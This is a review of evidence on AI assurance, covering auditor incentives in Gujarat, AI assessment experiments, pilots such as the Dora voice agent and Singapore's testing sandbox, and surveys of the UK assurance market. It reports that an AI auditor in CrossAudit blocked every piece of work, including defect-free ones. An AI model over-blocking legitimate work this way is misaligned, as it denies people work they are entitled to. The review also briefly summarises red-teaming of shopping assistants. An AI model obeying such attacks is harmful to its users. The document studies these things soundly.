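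The rule and the standard also differed in more than wording, because Wyoming and South Dakota law point to different states. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) suggests that many judges thought the cap was unjust. Only 31% of judges applied it, although the law required 46% to do so. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, which fits the idea that a judge who dislikes a result can avoid it more easily under a standard. A later summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), adds that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the accident's location anyway.

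Posner and Saran gave the same documents to OpenAI's GPT-5 200 times. It reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

This consistency would be useful in an AI assessor because a bank's result would not depend on which assessor it got. However, a perfect score under both types of law means that the case was too easy to show whether GPT-5 performs worse under standards than under rules. The researchers had also built in a correct answer, but a judge who departed from it may have been using the discretion that a standard is supposed to provide, and Posner and Saran themselves question whether such departures are errors. An AI assessor that always gave the same answer about whether a loan system was fair would be consistent, but not necessarily right.

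### Who pays the auditor

All these experiments changed the wording of a requirement. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat kept the requirements the same and changed the auditors' incentives.

The requirements were precise. For example, a plant's boiler could emit no more than 150 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic metre. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who took readings and reported them to the plant and the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

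Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They studied 473 plants and randomly selected about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
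- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but 59% of the independent readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

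| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from finding more honest auditors.

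Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants had good reason to worry about accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. About 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off in the year before the experiment. This is unusually good evidence because it shows that better auditing led to an actual reduction in harm.

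The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

The Gujarat limits were very clear, and auditors still falsified the readings. A clear rule therefore offers little protection when the client chooses and pays the auditor. But every plant faced the same limits, so the experiment does not show whether principles would have led to more or fewer false reports.

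Separating the effect of the type of standard from the effect of who pays the assessor would take an experiment with four groups. Some assessors would apply a rule and others a principle. The client would pay half of the assessors using each type of standard, and a central fund would pay the rest. *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type* (Jamal and Tan, 2010) reports an accounting experiment with a related design, in which the participants were financial managers with an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet. For AI, researchers could give every assessor the same loan software, with a bias added to some copies, and count the missed problems and false alarms.

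### Repeating a measurement and repeating a judgement

Gujarat's independent checks would suit some AI tests very well. If an auditor reports an approval ratio of 0.82, a second tester can run the same version of the software on the same applications and should get the same number. This is easier than checking pollution, which varies from day to day. A regulator could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of all bias tests and stop using auditors whose numbers were wrong.

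A verdict that lending is fair has no true value of this kind, and two honest assessors could prefer different measures from the loan example. A regulator could check that both assessors reported the figures accurately and considered the main objections, but it could not score their conclusions against an independent reading.

This affects which of the Gujarat reforms an AI regulator could copy. Random assignment and central payment would remove the incentive to please the client, whatever the assessor was judging. Paying assessors for accuracy would work for measurements but could backfire for judgements. If the regulator paid them for agreeing with a second opinion, they would earn the most by guessing the conventional answer, and an assessor who noticed something unusual would lose money by reporting it.

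The plants also cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, whereas managers can ignore a voluntary audit of an AI system.

### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics meant to influence engineers directly, before any audit. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

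Participants imagined that they had joined a company as lead developer, then chose what to do in 11 situations, including ones about collecting users' data, being honest with customers and writing software to cheat an emissions test. About half saw the ACM code, while the others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, for either students or professionals. In one of them, developers could download their employer's data to a personal hard drive to work at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have done so, compared with six of the 56 who had not seen it.

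This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a list of principles will change behaviour by itself, but the experiment was fairly small. Among the professionals, it would have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points about half the time on questions where opinion was evenly split. It also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

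The comparison was also limited to a detailed set of principles and a vague one, with no rules or checking. The result is therefore evidence against relying on published principles alone, but it provides little evidence about assurance.

Nineteen of the students recognised the emissions case as the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to write it. The researchers had not assigned this knowledge at random, so the students who followed the news may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result suggests that real examples of harm might influence decisions more than general statements do.

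Companies now also write ethical instructions for AI coding agents. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, 2026) examined 40,079 files that tell such agents how to behave and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of them. No one has yet tested whether the agents follow these statements, so there is no equivalent of the ACM experiment for them.

### Experiments on AI assessments

Recent experiments on AI assessments vary the help that assessors receive, and none compares principles with rules. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a test in which 29 practitioners looked for harms under Microsoft's fairness goals, with or without stories to prompt them. In *Privy* (2025), 24 practitioners wrote privacy impact assessments using either an AI tool or a template, and 13 privacy experts rated the reports without knowing which method had been used. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming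 for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) covers workshops with 90 people from law and AI engineering. Researchers could easily adapt these designs by giving half of the participants a broad fairness goal and the other half a list of specific checks, then having experts rate the results blind.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 auditors to try to make AI shopping assistants misbehave, with and without help from other AI systems. With help, the average success rate of the auditors' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks.

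However, the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes. This is the automation bias that the ICO warns about. The bias matters more for a principle than for a rule, because applying a principle relies more on judgement, and an assessor who copies the AI's verdict is not exercising any.

AI auditors also disagree about what written rules mean. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a test in which a GPT-family auditor and a Claude-family auditor applied the same rulebook to 30 pieces of scientific work, 20 of which contained a total of 43 known defects. The GPT auditor reported 113 findings and the Claude auditor 63. The GPT auditor caught 41 of the 43 defects on lenient scoring and 37 on strict scoring, but it blocked all 30 pieces, including the 10 with no known defects.

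An auditor that flags everything will find most problems. When the researchers shuffled the defects at random, one auditor still matched about 32 of the 43 by chance. The researchers also rewrote one rule so that an ordinary program, instead of an AI model, would make any comparison that a program could settle. The bank could do the same with its approval ratio and leave human or AI auditors to judge whether 0.80 is the right threshold.

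## Case studies and pilots of AI assurance

Most of the experiments above used invented cases or artificial tasks. Someone assuring a real system also has to find out who built it, get the data and persuade busy staff to answer questions. Five attempts since 2021 give some idea of how this works in practice. They covered a drug company's AI projects, a telephone service for hospital patients, commercial applications in Singapore, tools that detect illegal material online, and two systems at large organisations.

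### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

In 2021, the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca underwent an ethics-based audit by an outside auditor. Mökander and colleagues observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for the audit and went through it.

Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi found that AstraZeneca's main difficulties were ordinary problems of running a large company, which a better fairness metric would not have solved. The company had to apply the same standards across a decentralised organisation, decide what the audit should cover, explain the changes to staff, and measure the results.

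Mökander concluded that such audits have significant limitations but help organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks. AstraZeneca funded his doctorate and gave him access to internal material, so he could see more than most outsiders but depended on the company for money and evidence.

### Four workshops on a medical voice agent

Dora is a voice agent that telephones patients after routine treatment, such as cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. By 2023, twelve trusts in Britain's National Health Service had commissioned it from its developer, Ufonia. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter et al., 2023) describes the first attempt to apply PRAISE, the York template for ethical assurance cases, to a real system. Three of the six authors worked at Ufonia and three at York.

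The team worked through the template in four workshops, covering patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and Ufonia.

There was already a fair amount of evidence about Dora itself. In one study, an ophthalmologist assessed cataract patients without knowing Dora's recommendations. Dora flagged 94% of the patients who needed attention and cleared 86% of the rest. In another, 445 (60%) of the 742 patients who completed a call needed no appointment with a clinician afterwards. An economic analysis that compared 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 standard ones estimated a saving of about £2,550, or less than £30 per patient.

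Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients need to see a clinician. At these rates, Dora would miss about six of them and refer about 126 patients who don't need to see one. Whether six is acceptable depends largely on how many a nurse would miss on the same calls. Kaas and colleagues list the safety of calls made by humans as still needing research.

The workshops were most useful for drawing attention to the risks to clinicians, which had received less thought than the risks to patients, hospitals and Ufonia. If Dora handles the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out faster, and trainees may lose a chance to practise. Hospitals decide whether to adopt Dora, so individual clinicians have little opportunity to refuse it, but might still be blamed if something goes wrong. Clinicians also find it harder to intervene once the calls begin, because Dora can ring 80 patients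 at once. This capacity is one of its main advantages, so hospitals cannot easily give clinicians more control without losing some of the benefit.

The team struggled to apply the principle of autonomy. PRAISE prohibits "undue" limits on people's autonomy, but doctors in a public health service already follow many protocols that they did not choose, and patients can often opt out of a form of care without having opted in. The team left open what would count as undue. It provisionally found that Dora did not clearly give any group an unacceptable combination of risks and benefits. However, this finding assumed that the limits on autonomy were not undue, which the workshops were supposed to establish.

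The participants suggested that hospitals offer patients a call from a human or a number to ring, clarify who is responsible for mistakes, and give clinicians opportunities to develop their skills. Kaas and colleagues do not report that anyone adopted these suggestions. They planned to invite patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators to later workshops. This seems important because the main findings concerned clinicians and the patients Dora serves badly, such as those who do not speak English well.

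### Outside testers in Singapore

The AI Verify Foundation, which publishes the AI Verify toolkit, ran a trial from February to May 2025. It brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of them were based in Singapore. Each application had to be live or intended to go live, and the testers had to examine the whole application as well as the model inside it.

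According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each deployer began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccuracy was the most common, named for 15 applications, compared with five for unfair bias. The deployer and tester then had to turn each risk into something they could measure.

| Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
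| Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether amounts, dates, names and key instructions were present and correct |
| Synapxe's health chatbot | Unsafe content | How well it blocked requests outside its policy |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Wrongly refusing to help | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |

The airport's measure counts a lost benefit. A chatbot that refuses every awkward question would do well on a safety test but would be little use to a passenger who has missed a flight.

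Even standard measures needed interpretation. Testers often check whether a summary is "faithful" to its source, which can mean that the source supports everything in the summary or only that nothing in the source contradicts it. If a medical report does not mention family history and the summary says the patient has no family history of cancer, the summary is faithful in the second sense but not the first.

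Changi General Hospital used AI to summarise medical reports and recommend how often to monitor each patient. A colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong may be useless even if the rest is good, but a general quality score might give every fact equal weight. The hospital's tester, Softserve, therefore added two checks. It compared the facts the AI had extracted with an expert's version, and it ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what the recommendation should have been. Ordinary software could do both comparisons, so the hospital relied less on a second AI model to judge the first.

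Many of the pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. This seems manageable for a bank or a hospital. The most common difficulty, which 13 of the 17 reported, was finding or creating suitable test data. In five cases, testers also faced confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions. Across the pilot, such restrictions limited access to test data, the instructions given to the AI and even the application itself.

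Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. If a fault affects 1% of answers, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of revealing it, but if it affects one answer in 1,000, the chance is only 26%. Catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 random prompts, not the roughly 10,000 claimed in a contribution to the report from Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms. With 10,000, the chance of seeing such a failure even once is 63%. Testers who want to find rare faults therefore need either very many tests or a good idea of where to look. Several firms tried the second approach by attacking the applications or simulating unusual customers.

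The organisers chose not to ask for the test results. Their report explains how the firms tested the applications, but not how many applications had serious faults or how many deployers fixed them. This choice probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it left the report without the most useful evidence about whether the testing worked.

The AI Verify Foundation kept this arrangement when it set up a permanent successor in July 2025. Under the rules in its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results remain confidential to the deployer and tester unless they agree otherwise. Participants publish limited details of their methods, can avoid involving regulators, and should not expect a certificate. The foundation was working towards paying part of the testers' fees. It also warned that testers might use the scheme to win business, especially if they had already done a test for free.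 A tester who hopes for a paid contract has a reason to be lenient with the deployer, as the auditors in Gujarat did before the reforms.

The sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Changi General Hospital and Fourtitude, which makes customer service chatbots, had taken part in the pilot and returned with different testers, which suggests they found the first round worthwhile. Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms, which pilot participants had requested. They had also asked for common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result.

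### Turning "accuracy" into points

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to require online services to use accredited tools that detect terrorist content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. To be accredited, the tools must meet minimum standards of accuracy, so accuracy first had to be defined.

The share of items that a tool classifies correctly would be a nearly useless measure of its performance. Suppose that people upload 10 million images to a service in a day and 1,000 of them are illegal. A tool that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. A better tool might catch 900 of the illegal images and wrongly flag 0.1% of the innocent ones, or about 10,000 images, so only about 8% of the images it flagged would be illegal. If the developer had tested the same tool on 1,000 illegal and 1,000 innocent images, almost everything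 it flagged would have been illegal.

Ofcom's *Technology Notices Consultation* (December 2024) proposed judging accuracy under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) divides these principles into objectives and gives example questions that an assessor could score.

| Stage | Content |
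|---|---|
| Principle | Technical performance |
| Objective | The developer has thoroughly evaluated the tool, including its false positive rate, and used the results to decide that it suits its intended setting |
| Question | How well does the tool perform overall, and how does this show that it is suitable? |
| 5 points | Independently verified results from large, diverse and representative tests, with detailed breakdowns |
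| 1 point | Some numerical results, from limited or non-diverse data |
| 0 points | Too little evidence, or evidence that appears misleading or inaccurate |

This is much easier to audit than "the tool should be accurate". The false positive rate is compulsory, which protects people whose innocent pictures or messages the tool might flag. But Ofcom sets no maximum rate in this question, and the assessor still has to decide whether a dataset is "limited" or "diverse".

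Three of the four people who wrote up this work as a case study were on Ofcom's staff. Cross, Gutmann and colleagues (2025), in *From AI Principles to AI Assurance*, name three obstacles to turning principles into objective criteria for an audit:

- Principles are inherently subjective.
- Each kind of AI application needs a framework tailored to it.
- The information that auditors gather may be unreliable.

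The scoring system only partly removes the first obstacle. Ofcom's examples have no scores between one point and five, so two honest assessors who disagreed about whether a dataset was diverse enough could give very different scores.

Ofcom kept its standards general and put the detail into the questions it uses to assess each tool. Whether content counts as terrorist often depends on context, since a news report and a propaganda video may use the same footage. Ofcom says it made the standards "deliberately principles-based" so that they could cover both terrorism and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It uses the questions to request evidence suited to the tool, such as tests at different resolutions for images or different lengths for text, and can revise them as technology changes. Ofcom would consider how a tool performs on a particular platform later, when deciding whether to require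 that platform to use it.

The third obstacle is the most serious, because the applicant supplies the evidence. A senior person must sign off the application, though Ofcom accepts that this does not guarantee its accuracy. Some developers have never had access to the data used to train or test their tools, and they may explain why they cannot answer certain questions.

The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, suggested testing different tools on the same datasets to build trust. Ofcom decided not to require this, replying that there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether a developer had run the tests honestly or had processed the data to make its tool look better. This is a reasonable objection to letting developers test their own tools on a shared dataset, but it applies at least as strongly when they also choose the dataset.

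Ofcom could have avoided the problem by having an independent body run the tests, which it suggested in 2024 as an optional second stage. But MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported in May that Ofcom had rejected compulsory independent testing. Developers still have some incentive to pay for independent verification, because it can earn them the higher score.

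Preparing the scheme took years. PUBLIC's *Technology Accreditation Feasibility Study Report* draws on research from April to August 2025, and Ofcom (2025) advertised a £124,825 contract for a study of how to set up the scheme over the same months. The government published the final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content (2026)*, on 4 September 2026. The scheme did not yet exist when Ofcom gave its advice in May, so this case shows how a regulator can write criteria but not whether those criteria identify the better tools.

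### Interviewing the people behind a system

Assessors who only read documents can miss problems that staff know about. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that relies heavily on interviews. Its four parts match the stages of an assessor's work.

A responsibility matrix shows who should be involved at each stage of a system's life, from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring it after launch. It covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each group.

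The assessor uses a maturity matrix to grade each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Process and outcome are graded separately, so a careful team can get a good process grade and a bad outcome grade. For organisational feasibility, for example, a team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how staff do the task today, and the lowest outcome grade if the existing method beats the AI system in every relevant respect.

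Finally, a report template sets out an overall grade and recommendations. The lowest grade is for cases where the assessor did not get enough access to carry out the evaluation, so a company cannot get a better result by hiding evidence.

The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, tried the framework on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents. They interviewed four people who had worked on it, for one to two hours each. A leader said the company had started the project because it was eager to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The team had not properly consulted the intended users, who disliked the tool, and the company never deployed it.

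The second was a public agency's system for helping to allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three users. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some interviewees struggled to remember early decisions. One user wanted to know how the model would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. This user also found some of the questions hard to relate to their work, and thought that people seeking housing, whom the researchers did not interview, might not understand them at all.

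Testing the model alone would probably have missed most of these important problems. But the tagging tool had already been discontinued, so its staff knew that it had failed and had had time to work out why. Getting a team to admit that nobody wants its product is much harder while the project is still running. The researchers had also used the first set of interviews to help design the maturity matrix before applying it to the same tool, so the housing system is the better test.

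The bigger limitation is that Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews but could hardly test the part of the framework used to grade outcomes. An assessor with so little access might have to give a client the lowest overall grade.

The researchers also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation on the framework and asked for their views. None of the experts had used the framework, but they generally found it comprehensive and easy to learn, although one said it was too high-level and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. The consultancy PwC, which tested two of the applications in Singapore, sponsored the centre that helped fund the research.

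### What the trials measured

The table compares the five trials. The effort figures are incomplete, because most of the accounts do not give a total cost.

| Trial | Who did the checking | Known effort | Evidence of later harm or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | An outside auditor | 12 months of observation, including preparation | The researchers listed measuring outcomes among the difficulties |
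| Dora | Researchers and the developer's staff | Four workshops | Studies of Dora, but none of the workshops' effect |
| Singapore's pilot | Outside testing firms | Often 50 to 100 hours per application | None published |
| Online safety tools | Ofcom or a body it appoints, once the scheme starts | A study worth £124,825, plus Ofcom's own work | None, because the scheme had not started |
| Tagging and housing systems | University researchers | 11 interviews of one to two hours | None |

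In each of the last four cases, somebody had to rewrite a general principle before anyone could use it, and the main difference was who did so. Ofcom drafted one set of questions for every developer, which makes the results easier to compare. Each pair in Singapore chose its own measures, which suited the application but made comparison almost impossible. A deployer that chooses its own risks can also leave out those that would embarrass it. The Dora team had the least success with rewriting because nobody had settled what "undue" meant in a hospital.

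All of the trials depended on the cooperation of the organisation being examined. Singapore's testers depended on it least, since they could run an application and observe what it did. Kim and colleagues had to rely on what employees remembered and chose to tell them. For Dora, Ufonia employees co-wrote both the patient survey and the study of completed calls. This does not make the figures wrong, but a sceptical hospital would want someone outside Ufonia to repeat the studies.

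The Dora studies are the only ones here that measured benefits to patients or hospitals, and they measured the benefits of the voice agent. Nobody has reported measuring the benefit of the assurance case, which would require comparing hospitals that made the suggested changes with similar hospitals that did not, and counting missed complications, complaints or burnt-out clinicians in each group.

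### Why volunteers cannot show that assurance works

A pilot can show that something is feasible. In Singapore in 2025, several outside firms tested companies' chatbots in a few weeks without seeing the companies' trade secrets, which a company might previously have doubted was possible. This is good evidence that others could do the same.

Relying on volunteers makes it much harder to learn whether testing makes AI safer, because companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average. One expert whom Kim and colleagues interviewed could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. If most companies are that reluctant, those that take part are unusual.

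Suppose 100 companies have customer service chatbots. Thirty are careful, and their chatbots give harmful answers to 2% of difficult questions. The other 70 are careless, and their chatbots give harmful answers to 10%. If only the careful companies join a testing scheme, a survey will find that members' chatbots give harmful answers one-fifth as often as non-members', even if the scheme has no effect.

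Comparing each company before and after it joins would help, but not enough. Underlying models improve quickly, so most chatbots would probably give fewer harmful answers a year later even without testing. Companies may also join just after something has gone wrong, when they were about to fix it anyway. The same problems would affect any attempt to judge other voluntary schemes by their members' results, including the UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing.

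Companies that volunteer for testing may also respond differently to the results. They presumably want to know about faults and have budgets to fix them, whereas a company that joins because the law requires it might choose the most lenient tester and ignore the report. A scheme that works well for volunteers could therefore do little for companies that are required to join, which are likely the ones regulators worry about most.

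Kim and colleagues say that properly assessing their framework's effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years. A popular testing scheme could run a simpler version. Singapore's sandbox, for example, could accept eligible applications in a random order, testing the first half immediately and the rest after a year. Just before testing began on the second group, an independent team could run the same hidden tests on all the applications and count the serious faults.

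The main obstacle would be finding enough applications. If 40% of untested applications had a serious fault and testing cut this to 20%, the study would need about 160 applications, 80 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than five times as many as the sandbox had tested by May 2026. The deployers would also have to let the researchers see the results.

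## Surveys of tools and of the assurance market

Surveys cover hundreds of tools and firms, but in much less detail than pilots, which follow a handful of systems closely. Most surveys count what exists without testing whether it works.

### The OECD's catalogue

The OECD keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It once listed more than 1,000 tools, but by 31 July 2025 the total had fallen to 939 because a review had removed some frameworks. According to RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), the catalogue does not assess whether the tools are relevant or effective, and there is little evidence that organisations use any of them widely.

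Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a publicly funded research programme, based its review on a single online workshop in April 2025. Research projects, institutes and the British government gave five presentations, which the participants then discussed in groups. Nobody sampled the catalogue or surveyed companies, so "little evidence" of wide use means only that the participants knew of little evidence.

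The participants suggested several reasons why companies might ignore the tools. Companies tend to keep their existing procedures unless a law or a threat to their reputation makes them change, and they feel less pressure if they never see the law enforced. They also worry that a toolkit will soon be out of date. Small companies lack the time and expertise to choose between similar products. Developers often write toolkits without much input from the intended users.

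The worry about tools going out of date seems justified. Researchers at the universities of Bristol and Antwerp produced a guide to transparency requirements for companies with fewer than 250 employees, but lacked the capacity to update it as the law and the technology changed. Kaplow's point about the cost of rewriting rules also applies to toolkits, even when their principles stay the same.

RAi UK also criticises many of the tools for concentrating on documentation, relying on self-assessment, and neglecting what happens after deployment. It adds that the tools rarely prompt an organisation to consider whether it should use AI at all. Australia's framework for government is better than most in this respect because it prompts agencies to consider non-AI alternatives.

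One of the projects at the workshop did study a tool in use, a set of cards with questions about 16 aspects of responsible innovation. Researchers gave the cards to delivery managers at the IT company Kainos, the project's main industry partner, and surveyed the managers every week for eight weeks. The managers liked the cards and found that they helped teams reflect and plan, although some worried about the extra time and how clients would react. The researchers reported no comparison with teams that did not have the cards, so it is unclear whether the cards changed the systems the teams built.

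### Tools that use faulty methods

An earlier report, *Risky Analysis* by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, checked AI governance tools for faulty methods. The UK government cites the report's finding that as many as 38% of the tools may use metrics that could result in harm. For example, a tool might apply the American four-fifths rule to lending in another country, where the rule has no legal standing. A bank that followed the tool's instructions perfectly would get a misleading answer.

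The 38% is a share of the tools the Forum examined, so it may not hold for the whole market. The figure also describes what the tools contain, not how companies use them, and a company might use a tool without relying on its worst metric. A tool with sound metrics can still miss most problems.

RAi UK reported in 2025 that empirical research on organisations using these toolkits was still lacking, so there is no obvious replacement for the Forum's figure. Researchers could fairly easily design a better survey. They could draw 100 tools at random from the 939 in the catalogue and check their methods, which would estimate the share with faulty metrics to within about nine percentage points. They could then run the testing tools on software with known faults and count how many each tool found.

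### The firms that sell assurance

In November 2024, the UK government reported that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, including 84 UK-based specialists. Its 2025 roadmap also includes an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms from the same analysis, so the size of the industry depends heavily on which firms are counted. According to the roadmap, third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

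The UK government estimated that the country's AI assurance market contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed about 12,500 people, or roughly 24 per firm. Relative to economic activity, it was larger than the markets in the United States, Germany and France. The government thinks it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

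There does not seem to be a newer count. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for an event in September, still used the 2024 figures, as did *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* from BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT.

These numbers measure how much assurance firms sell, not how many systems the firms checked, how many faults they found, or how often clients fixed those faults. An auditor who passes every client can contribute as much to the economy as one who catches every fault, and might attract more business.

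Demand is also weaker than the number of suppliers suggests. In an assessment quoted by RAi UK, the government attributed this to customers' limited understanding of the risks of AI, the relevant regulations and the value of assurance. Customers could also be reluctant because nobody has shown them that assurance works.

### Interviews with people in the industry

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession. The study was a collaboration between the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the researchers interviewed 15 people who audited AI, evaluated models, worked on technical standards or provided training and certification.

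The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should establish whether AI systems, and claims about them, are trustworthy. They also agreed that assurance requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience managing risk. Few people have all three, so most interviewees preferred teams of specialists to generalists.

They agreed much less about what the work consists of. Some, particularly those with experience in finance, wanted to reserve "audit" for an examination with precise standards and consequences, while others used the word for any service they sold. One said that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A qualification in "AI assurance" might therefore be weak evidence that its holder could test a particular system.

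Many interviewees were sceptical of standards that only check whether a process exists, usually citing the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. One auditor complained that a company could meet some of its criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount. AI Verify's "yes" and "no" boxes have a similar weakness. But judging how well a company carries out each process requires more judgement from the assessor, so a standard that measures this is harder to apply consistently across many firms.

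Nearly everyone interviewed thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. However, when the researchers asked who should certify assurance professionals, many suggested their own organisation. Several gave the same answer about who should set standards. The interviewees included the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity, which already train and certify AI auditors.

Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that their interviewees may have misaligned incentives. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how common a view is, though they can reveal disagreements and suggest explanations. The study also did not compare what the auditors said with the quality of their audits. Still, people who sell a service have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, so the auditors' complaints about standards deserve more weight than their praise for certification.

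### The government's roadmap

The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 names four obstacles to a market that customers can trust:

- Quality: customers cannot easily tell whether a service is any good. Some certificates for practitioners exist, but no issuer had accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).
- Skills: firms struggle to recruit people with the right combination of knowledge, and rely on training them in-house.
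- Information: clients may refuse to share data or models because they fear losing trade secrets. They may also share too much and create security risks.
- Innovation: new AI systems need new tests, but developers and assessors have few places to work on them together, and investors have weak incentives to pay for them.

The government considered several ways to improve quality, which differ mainly in whether somebody checks the assessor, the method or the firm.

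| Remedy | What somebody checks | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification | Whether a person has learned the required skills | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Nobody has agreed which skills to require |
| Professional registration | A person's existing skills and experience, against professional standards | An industry authority can uphold the standards | The field may be too young for such an authority |
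| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' services become more consistent | It is slow and costly, and may fix methods too early |
| Accreditation | Whether a firm is competent and impartial | Customers can find credible firms | There are few standards to check firms against |

Speed is most obviously a problem for process certification. Approval under a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average, according to a survey the roadmap cites. A method for testing AI agents could be out of date by the time it is approved.

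The government decided that making assurance a profession had the most potential in the near term, and that auditors might be a useful place to start. This is a reasonable response to the shortage of skills but a weaker one to the problem of quality, because a qualification shows that somebody can carry out a good audit, not that they did so for a particular client.

### Progress since the roadmap

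In June 2026, the government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which BCS leads. Its other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK leads a separate advisory group for industry.

The consortium's tasks for its first year include developing a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering practitioners, and a list of the information that assessors need from clients. By September 2026, work was under way on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements, according to techUK. There was still no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

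Accreditation has moved faster than the roadmap implied. In January 2026, BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing, reported that UKAS had granted BSI the world's first accreditation for certifying AI management systems. Customers now have better grounds to trust BSI's certificates, although an accredited body can still competently apply a weak standard. UKAS had been piloting this kind of accreditation with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that many of Groves and colleagues' interviewees criticised.

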